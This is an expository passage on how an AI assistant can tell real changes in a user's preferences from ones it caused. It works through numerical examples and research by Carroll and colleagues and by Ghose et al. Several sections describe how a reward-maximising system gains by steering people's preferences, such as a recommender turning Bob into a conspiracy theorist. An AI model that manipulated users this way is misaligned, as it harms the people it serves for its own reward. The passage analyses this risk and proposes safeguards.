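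Suppose a person values option A at 2 and option B at 1, and would always choose A if left alone. If the assistant steers them to B for five evenings, they come to value B at 3, while A stays at 2. The assistant is planning 40 evenings and can either leave the person alone or steer them to B every evening.

| How the assistant treats the change | Preferences it uses to judge each evening | Total if it leaves the person alone | Total if it steers |
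|---|---|---|---|
| As noise around a fixed preference | The original ones | 80 | 40 |
| As authentic drift | The ones held that evening | 80 | 110 |
| As authentic drift towards a better-informed view | The ones held at the end | 80 | 120 |
| As its own influence | The ones the person would have had without it | 80 | 40 |

An assistant that labels the change as authentic drift has an incentive to cause it. If it scores each evening by the preferences the person holds that evening, steering the person gives a higher total in any plan longer than ten evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. In that setting, a system that maximises reward as experienced at each moment will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than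 without it.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and every later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly the same objective, scoring each item by the user's preferences at the time. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because even the first showing then counts as a success.

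Labelling every change as noise removes the reward for changing Bob's mind, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and it will try to revive his interest if he loses it. This labelling also doesn't always prevent the system from influencing people. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition turns him into a miserable poet and then keeps encouraging him.

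An assistant can avoid some of this by judging by the preferences the person would have had without it. In the table, this gives the same totals as treating the change as noise, but the results differ if the person later changes on their own, for example after having a baby. An assistant that treats change as noise would resist the new preference, while one that uses this standard would accept it. But the second assistant would not help the person develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. It would also need to know what the person would have preferred without its help, which a record of assisted choices doesn't show.

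Planning only for the near future isn't a reliable solution either. It would stop the steering in the table, but some influence is rewarded immediately and does harm later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but gradually makes people trust the recommendations less.

The mathematics also can't determine which label is right. The numbers in the table could describe someone who grows to like a pleasant walk or someone who gets drawn into a betting shop along route B. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, since a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

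An assistant can also cause a change by wrongly detecting one. Suppose the person takes A 70% of the time when the app lists it first, and the top position adds 0.75 to a route's log-odds. After an accidental run of B, the assistant with the short memory puts B at the top. The person then takes A only 34% of the time, and B makes up most of the last five choices 78% of the time. The assistant treats these choices as more evidence that the person's preference has changed, when only the order of the list has. If the person gets used to B, they will eventually come to prefer it.

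### Acting while the diagnosis is open

The assistant can look for an action that is good under every explanation that is still plausible. Suppose a third route, C, is fairly quiet and fairly fast, and is only 0.2 worse than the person's favourite whether or not their preference has changed. Suggesting C is then better on average than suggesting A, which has an expected loss of 0.25, and the loss is never more than 0.2. If C were 0.3 worse, A would be the better suggestion on average, and often there is no good compromise. Also, if the person takes C every evening, the assistant learns nothing about whether they prefer A or B.

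*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with gathering evidence. A robot cooks with a person who may switch recipes without saying so. The robot does steps that many recipes share, so its work is useful whichever recipe the person has in mind, and the person is left with the more distinctive steps. When the person's steps no longer fit any recipe, the robot infers a switch and looks for earlier actions that are still relevant. It settled on the new recipe quickly and finished sooner than comparison methods, including ones that assumed a fixed goal.

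The robot infers a switch when none of the sets of past actions it is tracking fits any recipe. But it adds each new action to all of those sets, so it could mistake one wrong ingredient picked up by accident for a change of mind. The method also needs a list of possible goals. Its task is easier than the commuting assistant's, because a recipe's steps narrow down the goal much more than a choice between two routes does.

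For cases where the assistant may influence the person, Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter version of acting well under every explanation. The assistant should act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. This would rule out the steering in the table, because it scores 40 instead of 80 under the original preferences. It also rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories. But when a person's possible selves disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only option left. The other seven objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare can all leave at least one of those selves worse off than if the system didn't exist.

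The assistant can also prefer actions that are easy to undo. Suggesting B for ten evenings risks a loss of 11 if the person still prefers A by 1.10. Buying them a non-refundable pass for 200 trips on B risks a loss of 220. A trial is therefore reasonable on much weaker evidence than a permanent change. But the effect on the person may last after the assistant stops suggesting B. In the steering example, five evenings on B were enough to change what the person wanted, so a ten-evening trial would have produced the preference it was supposed to test.

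Asking again later works well only if the later answers would differ between the explanations. Suppose the person has come to prefer B, and the assistant wants to raise the odds of that explanation from 60:40 to 19:1. If the alternative is that the person is still choosing at random, the assistant will need about 125 more ordinary choices, because the chance of choosing A is similar under both explanations (40% and 50%). If tiredness caused the random choices and the assistant waits until the person is rested, someone who still preferred A would go back to choosing it 75% of the time, so about nine choices would be enough.

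While the assistant waits, the person's preferences may change again, and the person is left with a suggestion that may be wrong. Asking the person also can't reveal whether the assistant caused the change. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely say that he wants more conspiracy theories, however many times the system asks.
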